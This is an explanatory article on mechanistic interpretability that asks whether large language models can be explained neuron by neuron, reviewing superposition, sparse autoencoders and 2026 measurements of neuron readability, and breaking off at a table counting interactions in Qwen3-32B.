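# Can large AI models be understood neuron by neuron? The sceptical case and the alternative of compression and search

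## What does it mean to explain a neural network neuron by neuron?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial-intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review of the field by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), defines it as studying those computations and translating them into algorithms that a person can follow. The field exists because nobody writes the rules that a large language model follows. Developers start with a huge set of random numbers, the model's parameters, and a training procedure nudges them over trillions of attempts until the model predicts the next word of a text well. Researchers can read every parameter of the finished model and record the output of every internal component on any prompt. But "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation", as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language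 Models Are So Hard To Understand* put it in 2025, and they are little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

One way to explain a neural network is to take it apart into its smallest working units, the neurons, and find out what each one does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in any kind of reverse engineering: break the object into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. Going neuron by neuron assumes from the start that neurons are the right parts. Some researchers doubt that this can ever explain a very large model. They want a much shorter description of the model that still predicts what it does, and they expect an automated search, rather than a person, to find it.

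### What a neuron computes

Today's large language models are transformers, a network design that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers known as the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. A layer has two blocks. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the result as a sum:

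new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. In the plain design, the baseline for Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, each neuron has a list of input weights w, one for every number in the residual-stream vector x, and a constant b. The neuron multiplies each number by its weight, sums the products, adds the constant and replaces a negative total with zero:

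activation = max(0, x · w + b)

This single number is the neuron's whole output. The neuron multiplies this activation by another list of weights, the output vector d, and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions from all its neurons, plus a constant in some models.

Most current models use a gated neuron instead. Shazeer tested several versions, and the one that caught on, SwiGLU, gives each neuron two lists of input weights, g (the gate) and u (the "up" weights):

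activation = Swish(x · g) × (x · u), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. The gate sum therefore determines whether the neuron is on, while the up sum sets the sign of the activation and much of its size. Engineers call the three weight matrices the gate, up and down projections (*Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models*, 2024). The down projection holds the output vectors. SwiGLU cut the log-perplexity of Shazeer's test model, a measure of its prediction error, from 1.677 to 1.636 with the same number of parameters. Shazeer offered no explanation, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use this design,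 and describes the reasons for its success as still poorly understood.

For example, suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers, (2, 1), and a plain neuron has input weights (1, −1), constant 0 and output vector (0, 3). The weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so the activation is 1. The neuron therefore adds (0, 3), and the stream becomes (2, 4). If the stream had been (1, 2), the sum would have been −1, so the activation would have been 0 and the neuron would have added nothing.

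Suppose a gated neuron has gate weights (1, 0), up weights (1, −1) and the same output vector. For the input (2, 1), the gate sum is 2, Swish(2) is about 1.76 and the up sum is 1. The activation is therefore 1.76, and the neuron adds (0, 5.28). For (2, 3), the gate sum is also 2 but the up sum is −1, so the activation is −1.76 and the neuron subtracts 5.28 from the second number. For (−6, −5), the up sum is also −1, but Swish(−6) is only about −0.015, so the neuron adds almost nothing. A real model rescales the vector before it enters the MLP, and uses thousands of numbers and thousands of neurons per layer, but the operations are the same.

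After training, a neuron's output vector d stays fixed and only its multiplier changes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed push on the model's output that the context switches on or off. Explaining a neuron then means explaining both which inputs activate it and what its push does. The two answers can look quite different. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a neuron in a Llama model that pushes towards the word "John" on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so with negative activations, like the gated neuron above on (2, 3). An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

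Features have more reason to line up with single neurons than with single slots in the residual stream, although both are lists of numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why using word embeddings, the vectors from which the residual stream starts. If we applied an invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and undid it in the weights that come next, the model would behave identically but every slot would mean something different, so the slots are arbitrary. The same change doesn't work for neurons, because each neuron's activation passes separately through a nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of units a privileged basis. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

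### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, whether in one neuron or across many. The classic example comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some neurons in an early layer respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron to curves in one orientation. The paper gives seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. In one, the researchers generated images to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and got curves. In another, they rotated an image that activated one neuron, and its response faded as the neuron for the next orientation took over. In a third, they set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and the resulting neurons closely mimicked the originals. They still could not fully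 rule out that the neurons also respond to something else in rare cases.

Few features are as clearly defined as a curve. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define "feature" satisfactorily and considered three working definitions without committing to any. This matters because the number of features a neuron responds to depends on what counts as a single feature.

Features connect to form a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A neuron in the middle layers of InceptionV1, for example, detects cars from windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. In a language model the computation may be grammatical, such as preferring "like" to "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for this preference in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each candidate circuit by ablating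 every neuron outside it, which here means replacing the neuron's activation with its average, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. This measure, called faithfulness, is 1 if the circuit alone does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than a model with all the neurons ablated. They also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest. About a hundred neurons were enough to control the behaviour.

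Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, make it hard to explain a network neuron by neuron. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that activate it most contain whiskers and furry legs, or shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues concluded that it had not picked up some subtle likeness between cats and cars. Such neurons are hard to label, and they also make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

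Superposition, the leading hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist, holds that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. *Zoom In* introduced the idea with the car detector. In the next layer, the researchers saw no dedicated car neuron, and the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They reasoned that because cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer could still tell them apart, and the network could represent both with fewer neurons.

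Elhage and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two. A network can fit all five by representing them as arrows spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Each arrow has a component of about 0.31 along its nearest neighbours, so a feature that is fully on makes its neighbours look about 31 per cent on. Subtracting a small constant and setting negative results to zero removes this false signal, provided that few features are on at once. The demonstration is solid for toy networks, but the researchers called it "very unclear" what to generalise to real ones.

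If real networks do store features this way, the natural response is to look for the overlapping directions and ignore the neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train for this purpose. It takes a vector x of activations from the original model and computes a longer vector

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

where ReLU is the same cut-off at zero as in the plain neuron, and W, b and c are learned. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x from f while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is then a candidate feature, and any one activation vector comes out as a combination of a few active features from a large learned list. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example from an artificially simple language model with 512 neurons, in which one learned feature, a particular combination of neurons, represented "God".

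### How the field left neurons, and came back

Early interpretability work drew on the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, the principle that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. In the most ambitious version, the online journal Distill hosted an open collaboration in 2020 to go through InceptionV1 "neuron by neuron". The network has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to study by hand. Olah and colleagues, who launched the project with *Zoom In*, thought that with enough effort researchers could break down statements about a whole model's behaviour into statements about circuits. They listed polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle and hoped for some way of "unfolding" them.

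The obstacle looked much worse in language models. Shone and Dunlap name three observations that turned researchers away from neurons: single neurons activated on many unrelated inputs, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Two studies from 2023 measured the first problem. Researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Researchers at OpenAI labelled neurons automatically and found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by their most generous measure. From 2023, much of the field tried to avoid these problems by using sparse autoencoders to study learned features instead of neurons.

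Both figures appear in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who now thinks the field took a wrong turn. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, started the OpenAI project, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that the car circuit never showed superposition, because no later neuron reads the car back out of the dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape to show it. He also reports that most neurons in current language models are readable with better tools. In November, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published supporting measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, as did Shone and Dunlap separately. Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) objected in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The outline above, in which neurons failed and learned features replaced them, therefore describes what most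 researchers believed by 2023, and much of the evidence for it is in dispute again.

### The sceptical view as separate claims

The sceptical view of neuron-by-neuron explanation has no standard text. The version here combines ideas from several writers, each of whom holds part of it. It consists of five claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

1. Single neurons are not readable. Most neurons in a large model respond to such a mixture of inputs that no short description predicts when they activate or what they do.
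2. Readable neurons would not add up to an explanation of the whole. Even with a correct label on every neuron, the model's behaviour would lie in the interactions of very many of them, which the labels leave out.
3. Understanding is compression. To understand a model is to have a description that is much shorter than the model and still predicts it. The yardstick is description length, the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus whatever it leaves unexplained, so that a short theory with many exceptions earns no credit for its brevity.
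4. The compressed description is an abstract surrogate, a simpler model that researchers study in place of the original. Its parts need not match any neuron or layer. What ties it to the original is faithfulness, how well it matches what the original actually computes.
5. Only search can find it. The space of possible descriptions is too large for human insight, so an algorithm or an AI agent has to propose, test and select the candidates.

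Together these claims make a coherent programme, but people who know the evidence well accept some and reject others. Tigges and colleagues, for example, reject the claim that neurons are unreadable. They also reject surrogates, because they want to study the model "on its own terms rather than through a learned proxy". Yet they are enthusiastic about automation, and use AI agents to run the experiments that produce their neuron descriptions. They also care about brevity. A neuron could have failed their tests by taking extreme values on inputs "that no short description unifies". This criterion requires compression one neuron at a time, and implies nothing about whether the entire model has a short description.

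Researchers who use sparse autoencoders make nearly the opposite choice. They accept that neurons are unreadable and turn to a learned substitute, but the substitute is no shorter than what it replaces. Each autoencoder that Arora and colleagues used for comparison had eight times as many features as its input vectors had entries. A larger substitute can still be useful if its parts are easier to read.

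One can also reject the idea that understanding is compression and still share every doubt about neurons. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling it. This definition sets no limit on length, so an explanation with millions of entries, too long for anyone to read, would qualify if a machine could use it to predict the network's behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems where it could measure progress, a decision that does not depend on any theory of understanding.

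Compression does not require an abstract substitute for the model. The subject-verb circuit, for example, is a short description of one behaviour and consists entirely of the model's own neurons. It does not show whether a whole model can be described as compactly.

The claim about readability and the claim about adding up are the most clearly separate of the five, and readers confuse them most often. Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has an intelligible job, there could still be too many neurons to explain the whole network. inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger count, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Quanta Magazine also reported "self-repair", in which researchers deactivated one part of a model and other parts changed their behaviour to take over its function.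 A correct label for a neuron in the intact model may therefore not be enough to predict what happens without that neuron. A sceptic can give up the claim that single neurons are unreadable and keep the other four, but that claim influenced the field most in 2023, and it is the one the new measurements test directly.

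## Can single neurons be read in today's large models?

The belief that single neurons are unreadable came from measurements. But the two low scores of 2023, Anthropic's median of 0 out of 14 and OpenAI's 1.7 per cent, depend on both the neurons and the tools used to read them. A neuron that responds to a jumble of unrelated things would score 0, but so would one with a clear pattern that the examples did not reveal.

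Even labels that seemed to fit could mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) took sentences from several datasets and checked which ones most strongly activated a given neuron in the language model BERT. The top sentences within one dataset often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron's top sentences in another dataset had a different one. The same thing happened with combinations of neurons. This was partly because each dataset covers only a narrow slice of English. Shone and Dunlap cite this result as one reason researchers moved away from neurons.

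Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could read the units of nine image models. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then had to pick which of two new images would activate it more. They did no better on larger models or on models trained with more data. None of the newer models was easier to read than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

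### InceptionV1 revisited

When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. In his October 2026 essay, he attributes this to the architecture, which made the later layers learn badly, and to weak tools, which made the result look worse than it was. With a later, improved architecture and the same model size and training data, he now finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, identifies the newer architecture as ConvNeXt, which uses residual connections that let each layer add to a running vector, as in a transformer. Engineers adopted such changes to help deep layers learn, and the neurons became easier to interpret as a side effect.

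Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and says they are broadly legible at every size. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one might have separate neurons for many specific cars.

This is hard to reconcile with the human study, in which no newer model beat InceptionV1, but the two measure different things. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether strangers could predict a unit's response from a handful of images, while Cammarata spent months on the network with better tools and judged for himself whether the neurons made sense. His test is easier to pass because the person who finds an explanation also decides whether it is good.

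The tools matter because the best-known examples of tangled neurons depended on them. Feature visualisation adjusts an image step by step until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains how this can go wrong. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so the procedure can raise the activation by adding whiskers or fur, whatever the neuron mainly detects. Cammarata's team constrained the procedure to follow the way real photographs activate the neuron. They also looked at the images that suppress the neuron most, and sought an explanation of the neuron that covered both extremes.

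On this evidence, the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. This contradicts an older claim in *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory page on the forum LessWrong. The page considers whether such a neuron might detect a shared quality such as sleekness, in which case snakes and ferrets should also activate it, but reports that experiments found only cats and cars. If flames and fireboats also activate the neuron, those experiments missed them.

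The other famous example was the circuit in which Olah and colleagues saw a car feature spread over neurons for dogs. Cammarata's team had AI agents trace signals through this circuit and cut connections to see what changed. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons turned out to detect things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as a dog looking at the photographer or a car seen from the front. Their signal goes to both the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs, so no later layer has to recover a car feature from dog neurons.

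Superposition also predicts that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated features together. To test this, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. DeepTech深科技 reports that neurons for curves at particular angles were replaced by neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings, rather than by random mixtures. This is good evidence about one layer, but curves resemble each other anyway, so a broader category was available. Elhage and colleagues showed that features with nothing in common can overlap in toy networks, and that result still holds.

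Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains to a pattern he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron grows offshoots, which grow offshoots of their own. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 高 gives an example with images, in which a neuron might start with rapeseed flowers, spread to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and end up responding to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic.

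If a neuron grew from one meaning to the next, a known meaning shows us where to look for the others, whereas under superposition, with features packed together arbitrarily, it tells us almost nothing about them. But nearly any two things can be connected by a chain of small steps, so a chain worked out afterwards proves little. Watching the neuron grow during training is much better evidence. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, which still produced messy late layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They expanded to respond to reasonably related things. The next question is how often this holds in language models, where there are far more things for a neuron to respond to.

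### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. His team estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

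A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A gated neuron can have activations of either sign, so it can do a different job at each pole. The audit counts poles separately, so a neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles, even though the neuron has two jobs. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be clean in about 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9). The share of neurons with a single job overall would be lower still.

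The figures also depend on how far the auditor looks below a neuron's strongest activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Counting these weak responses makes a neuron look broader but, in Cammarata's experience, seldom arbitrary.

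How mixed a neuron looks depends partly on where the auditor draws the line between strong and weak activations. Suppose a neuron's strongest activation on a million tokens is 10. If the auditor counts everything above half the maximum, perhaps 300 tokens qualify. If the auditor counts the top 1 per cent, 10,000 tokens qualify, and most of them may be weak, so the neuron looks much more mixed. Cammarata distrusts any attempt to standardise the cutoff across neurons, because each has its own natural range.

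Auditors must also decide, for example, whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one job or two. Some apparent second jobs are mistakes of the tool. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated uses until Cammarata's team noticed that in many of them the next word was "boat". The tool had missed the connection because it used only the text before each activation.

Cammarata puts the share without arbitrary mixtures at about 97 per cent when he considers only strong activations in the sets he has examined more closely, though these samples are small. He added an overall score only because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he regards it as a rough guide. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the claim uses "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). The models, tools and standards behind the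 90 per cent figure and the 1.7 per cent of 2023 were all different, as DeepTech深科技 points out, so the two figures do not show that neurons have become fifty times more readable.

A better test of an explanation is whether it predicts something new. DeepTech深科技 describes a trial with 200 randomly chosen neurons, in which AI agents used existing explanations to write texts that should activate each neuron and near misses, similar in meaning, that should not. For the explanations that the researchers could assess, 76 per cent of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, against 11 per cent of the near misses. The near misses make the test demanding, because a vague label such as "something about ships" would fail it. The explanations are informative, but they still get about a quarter of the positive cases wrong.

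### From an essay to measurements

Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Less than four weeks later, Tigges and colleagues published experiments. They named three ways neurons might behave if the sceptics were right. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might take extreme values on inputs that no short description covers, or descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires.

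The researchers worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, according to inneratom-ai. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9 per cent.

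Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest. For a rough comparison, Shazeer found that gated neurons lowered his test model's log-perplexity, the same kind of measure, by about 2.4 per cent. The models and data differ, but 2.9 per cent is slightly more than the gain that made engineers switch to gated neurons. Each weak activation contributes little, but the model does use them. The loss may also be larger than average on particular kinds of text.

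The result nevertheless shows that neurons exert most of their influence through extreme activations, positive ones above the 97th percentile and negative ones below the 3rd. The stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely a description can capture it. If so, an explanation can be poor on weak activations and still cover most of what the neuron does. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues had already shown that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

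To find out how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues started by tracing which earlier neurons drove each of its activations and which later neurons used the result, rather than by comparing the texts that activate it. This gave them a small circuit around the neuron for each activation. They then grouped similar circuits into clusters, which they call modes. Two texts belong to the same mode if the neuron receives the same kind of signal and passes it on in the same way, however similar or different the texts look.

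Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. The others have only a few important modes. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but argue that their methods can separate the few uses each one has.

A neuron with a single mode can still respond to unrelated inputs, which is what "polysemantic" used to mean, so a sceptic could complain that the question has changed. But explaining what a model does requires knowing the neuron's role, and similarity between texts was only ever a clue to that. The harder problem is that clustering algorithms find groups in almost any data, so Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, and there is no particular reason to expect the network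 to use it as a unit. If its uses fell into modes as few and as neat as a real neuron's, the neatness would come from the method. This control matters because combinations of neurons in the BERT study had also seemed to have themes of their own. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons are "atomic units of computation".

They then tested descriptions written by AI agents. In the detection test, a judge model read a description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is easy for a neuron with a distinctive subject, because almost any description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from random ones. The near misses in the trial with 200 neurons were harder.

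The simulation test is stricter. The researchers first ablated the neuron and measured the damage to the model's predictions. A judge model then used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token, in the range where it fires strongly, and the researchers substituted these estimates for the real values. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. If ablation raised the loss on some passages by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that could be undone, a score of 73 per cent would mean undoing about 0.0058. A description that only named the right topic would score poorly, because the judge has to get the strength of the activation right at each token.

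In the last test, agents used the descriptions to write new text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to explain if the descriptions only summarised old examples. The result does not show that the descriptions are complete, because an agent that writes about Colorado can make the Colorado neuron fire more strongly than anything in the corpus without discovering that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

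### What a neuron contributes

Most labels describe the inputs that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap instead studied what each neuron adds to the residual stream, mainly to see whether the usual objections to neurons still hold for their outputs. They needed a way to translate output vectors into words.

They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much a small change in each number of the residual stream would change the model's later output. The effect varies with the context, so the lens averages the tables from a large number of token positions:

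effect of the neuron ≈ average Jacobian × output vector

From the result researchers can read off the words that the neuron makes more likely.

With this tool, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their "John" neuron, for example, looks polysemantic because a password-cracking program and a Gospel are unrelated, but it contributes the same name in both cases. A neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would not count towards the 1 per cent, because it never adds both at once.

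Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. They tested this by moving the outputs of neurons to other layers. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, so a neuron's contribution at layer 10 could mean something else by layer 20. If the meaning stays roughly fixed, one label can describe the contribution through most of the model, and researchers can compare neurons in different layers directly.

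They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so no single neuron stores the fact. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to it. Someone who reads them one at a time would therefore find relevant pieces, such as the name of a person or a place, rather than the fragments one would expect in superposition, which make sense only in combination.

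These results depend on how accurate the lens is. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The lens is also designed to find concepts that a model could put into words. For a neuron that handles something with no ready name, such as the position of a bracket in code, it might show nothing or give a misleading reading.

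### Other models, other texts and other directions

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from one model, and inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole MLP. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

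In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number of neurons that the model needed went up:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
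| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even the smallest Gemma model needed well over a third of its neurons, nearly five times the 7.8 per cent in the original experiment. Part of the gap arises because Tigges and colleagues left their model's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched and did not count its neurons. When inneratom-ai included them, the share of active neurons that the model kept rose to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12 per cent for the same loss.

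None of this shows that any particular neuron is unreadable, but another of inneratom-ai's findings bears more directly on readability. Neurons inside experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when they are measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. This may not be true of the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there. It has also announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90 per cent figure.

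The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen before. Explanations that work on familiar text are of limited use for that. testingthewaters suggests testing them on patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and similar documents that get special emphasis in training, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

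This is the BERT problem again, since a neuron's label can be right for one kind of text and wrong for another. The new work partly addresses this, because the texts that agents wrote to activate neurons were not in any dataset. But the agents wrote them from descriptions, so they explored uses somebody had already found. If a neuron has a separate role in jailbreaks, an agent with a description based on ordinary text would have no reason to look for it.

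Even if single neurons can be read, they may not be the best thing to read. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey et al., 2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. A principal component is a direction that runs across many neurons. The first is the direction along which the network's activations vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible at right angles to those before it. The paper used two measures of completeness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does, and a study with human participants. It found that neurons did worse on both completeness and interpretability, and attributed this to AlexNet's representations being distributed across neurons.

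AlexNet dates from 2012 and has no residual connections, so by Cammarata's account its neurons should be messy. The result does not show whether principal components would also do better than neurons in a current language model. It does compare neurons with an alternative, which a percentage of readable neurons does not. Even if 90 per cent of poles have one main job, some other set of directions might give shorter or more complete explanations.

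In the open models that researchers have examined, a short description usually predicts when a neuron will fire strongly on ordinary text, and the neuron's output usually has a recognisable meaning. The claim that most neurons in a large model are unreadable was reasonable in 2023, but it now looks wrong for these strong activations. The share of neurons that are readable is much less certain, because it depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single job. It is also still unclear whether neurons can be read on unusual prompts, which are often the ones people most want to understand.

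## Would a correct label for every neuron explain the whole model?

Even if every neuron in a large model had a short label that was correct, including for weak activations and strange prompts, the sceptics could still be right that readable neurons would not add up to an explanation. The 2026 measurements fell far short of that level of labelling.

Researchers who study a network's parts have generally agreed that labels alone are not the goal. Anthropic (2023) hoped to reason about an entire network by "understanding the function of each component, and how they interact". Sceptics think nearly all the difficulty lies in understanding how the components interact.

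### Why labels might not add up

The sceptics argue that a model's behaviour comes from interactions between its neurons, that these interactions far outnumber the neurons, and that a list of labels does not describe what the neurons compute together.

The premise about behaviour follows from how a transformer works. Each neuron only adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and the next word depends on the sum of these additions and those from attention. If some neurons push towards "Paris" and others towards "London", we can't tell from their labels which word the model will favour. We also need to know how strongly each neuron activates, which depends on the neurons and attention before it.

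Correct labels for individual neurons can leave out how a network combines their activations. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 when a sentence contains praise, and neuron B has an activation of 1 when it contains a negation such as "not". A later neuron might compute max(0, A − B), which is 1 for "The film was good" and 0 for "The film was not good". In another network, the later neuron might compute max(0, A + B − 1), which is 0 for the first sentence and 1 for the second. A and B have the same correct labels in both networks, but the later neuron gives opposite outputs for these two sentences.

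Labels on later neurons can carry much of the information about how earlier neurons interact. In the first network, the later neuron's label would be "praise without negation", which shows how A and B combine. But this label is slightly wrong. In "The film was not only good but moving", A and B are both 1, so the later neuron's activation is 0, although the sentence praises the film. A more accurate label would be "praise in a sentence with no negating word", which describes the wiring rather than the meaning. As labels become more accurate on unusual inputs, they may have to include more and more of the computation, until they are no longer short.

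Small errors can also build up. In their simulation test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a single neuron's activations with imperfect estimates. If researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once, the estimate for every later neuron would start from slightly wrong inputs. The errors might cancel out or grow, and researchers cannot learn which from a test on single neurons.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make a related argument about tools that explain one decision at a time, for example by showing which parts of an image led a classifier to its answer. Applying many such tools separately, they argue, does not reveal how a system works as a whole, and so gives little help in predicting what it will do in new situations, a problem they call "missing the forest for the trees". They recommend mechanistic interpretability as the remedy, and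 want researchers to use it to describe a network's functional organisation, meaning how its important components work together. Those components can be neurons, circuits or distributed patterns. Their objection therefore applies to a list of labels with no account of the organisation, and not to the study of neurons as such.

### Counting the interactions

Qwen3-32B, the model that Cammarata audited, has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons in each and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, according to its published configuration.

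| What to count | Calculation | Total |
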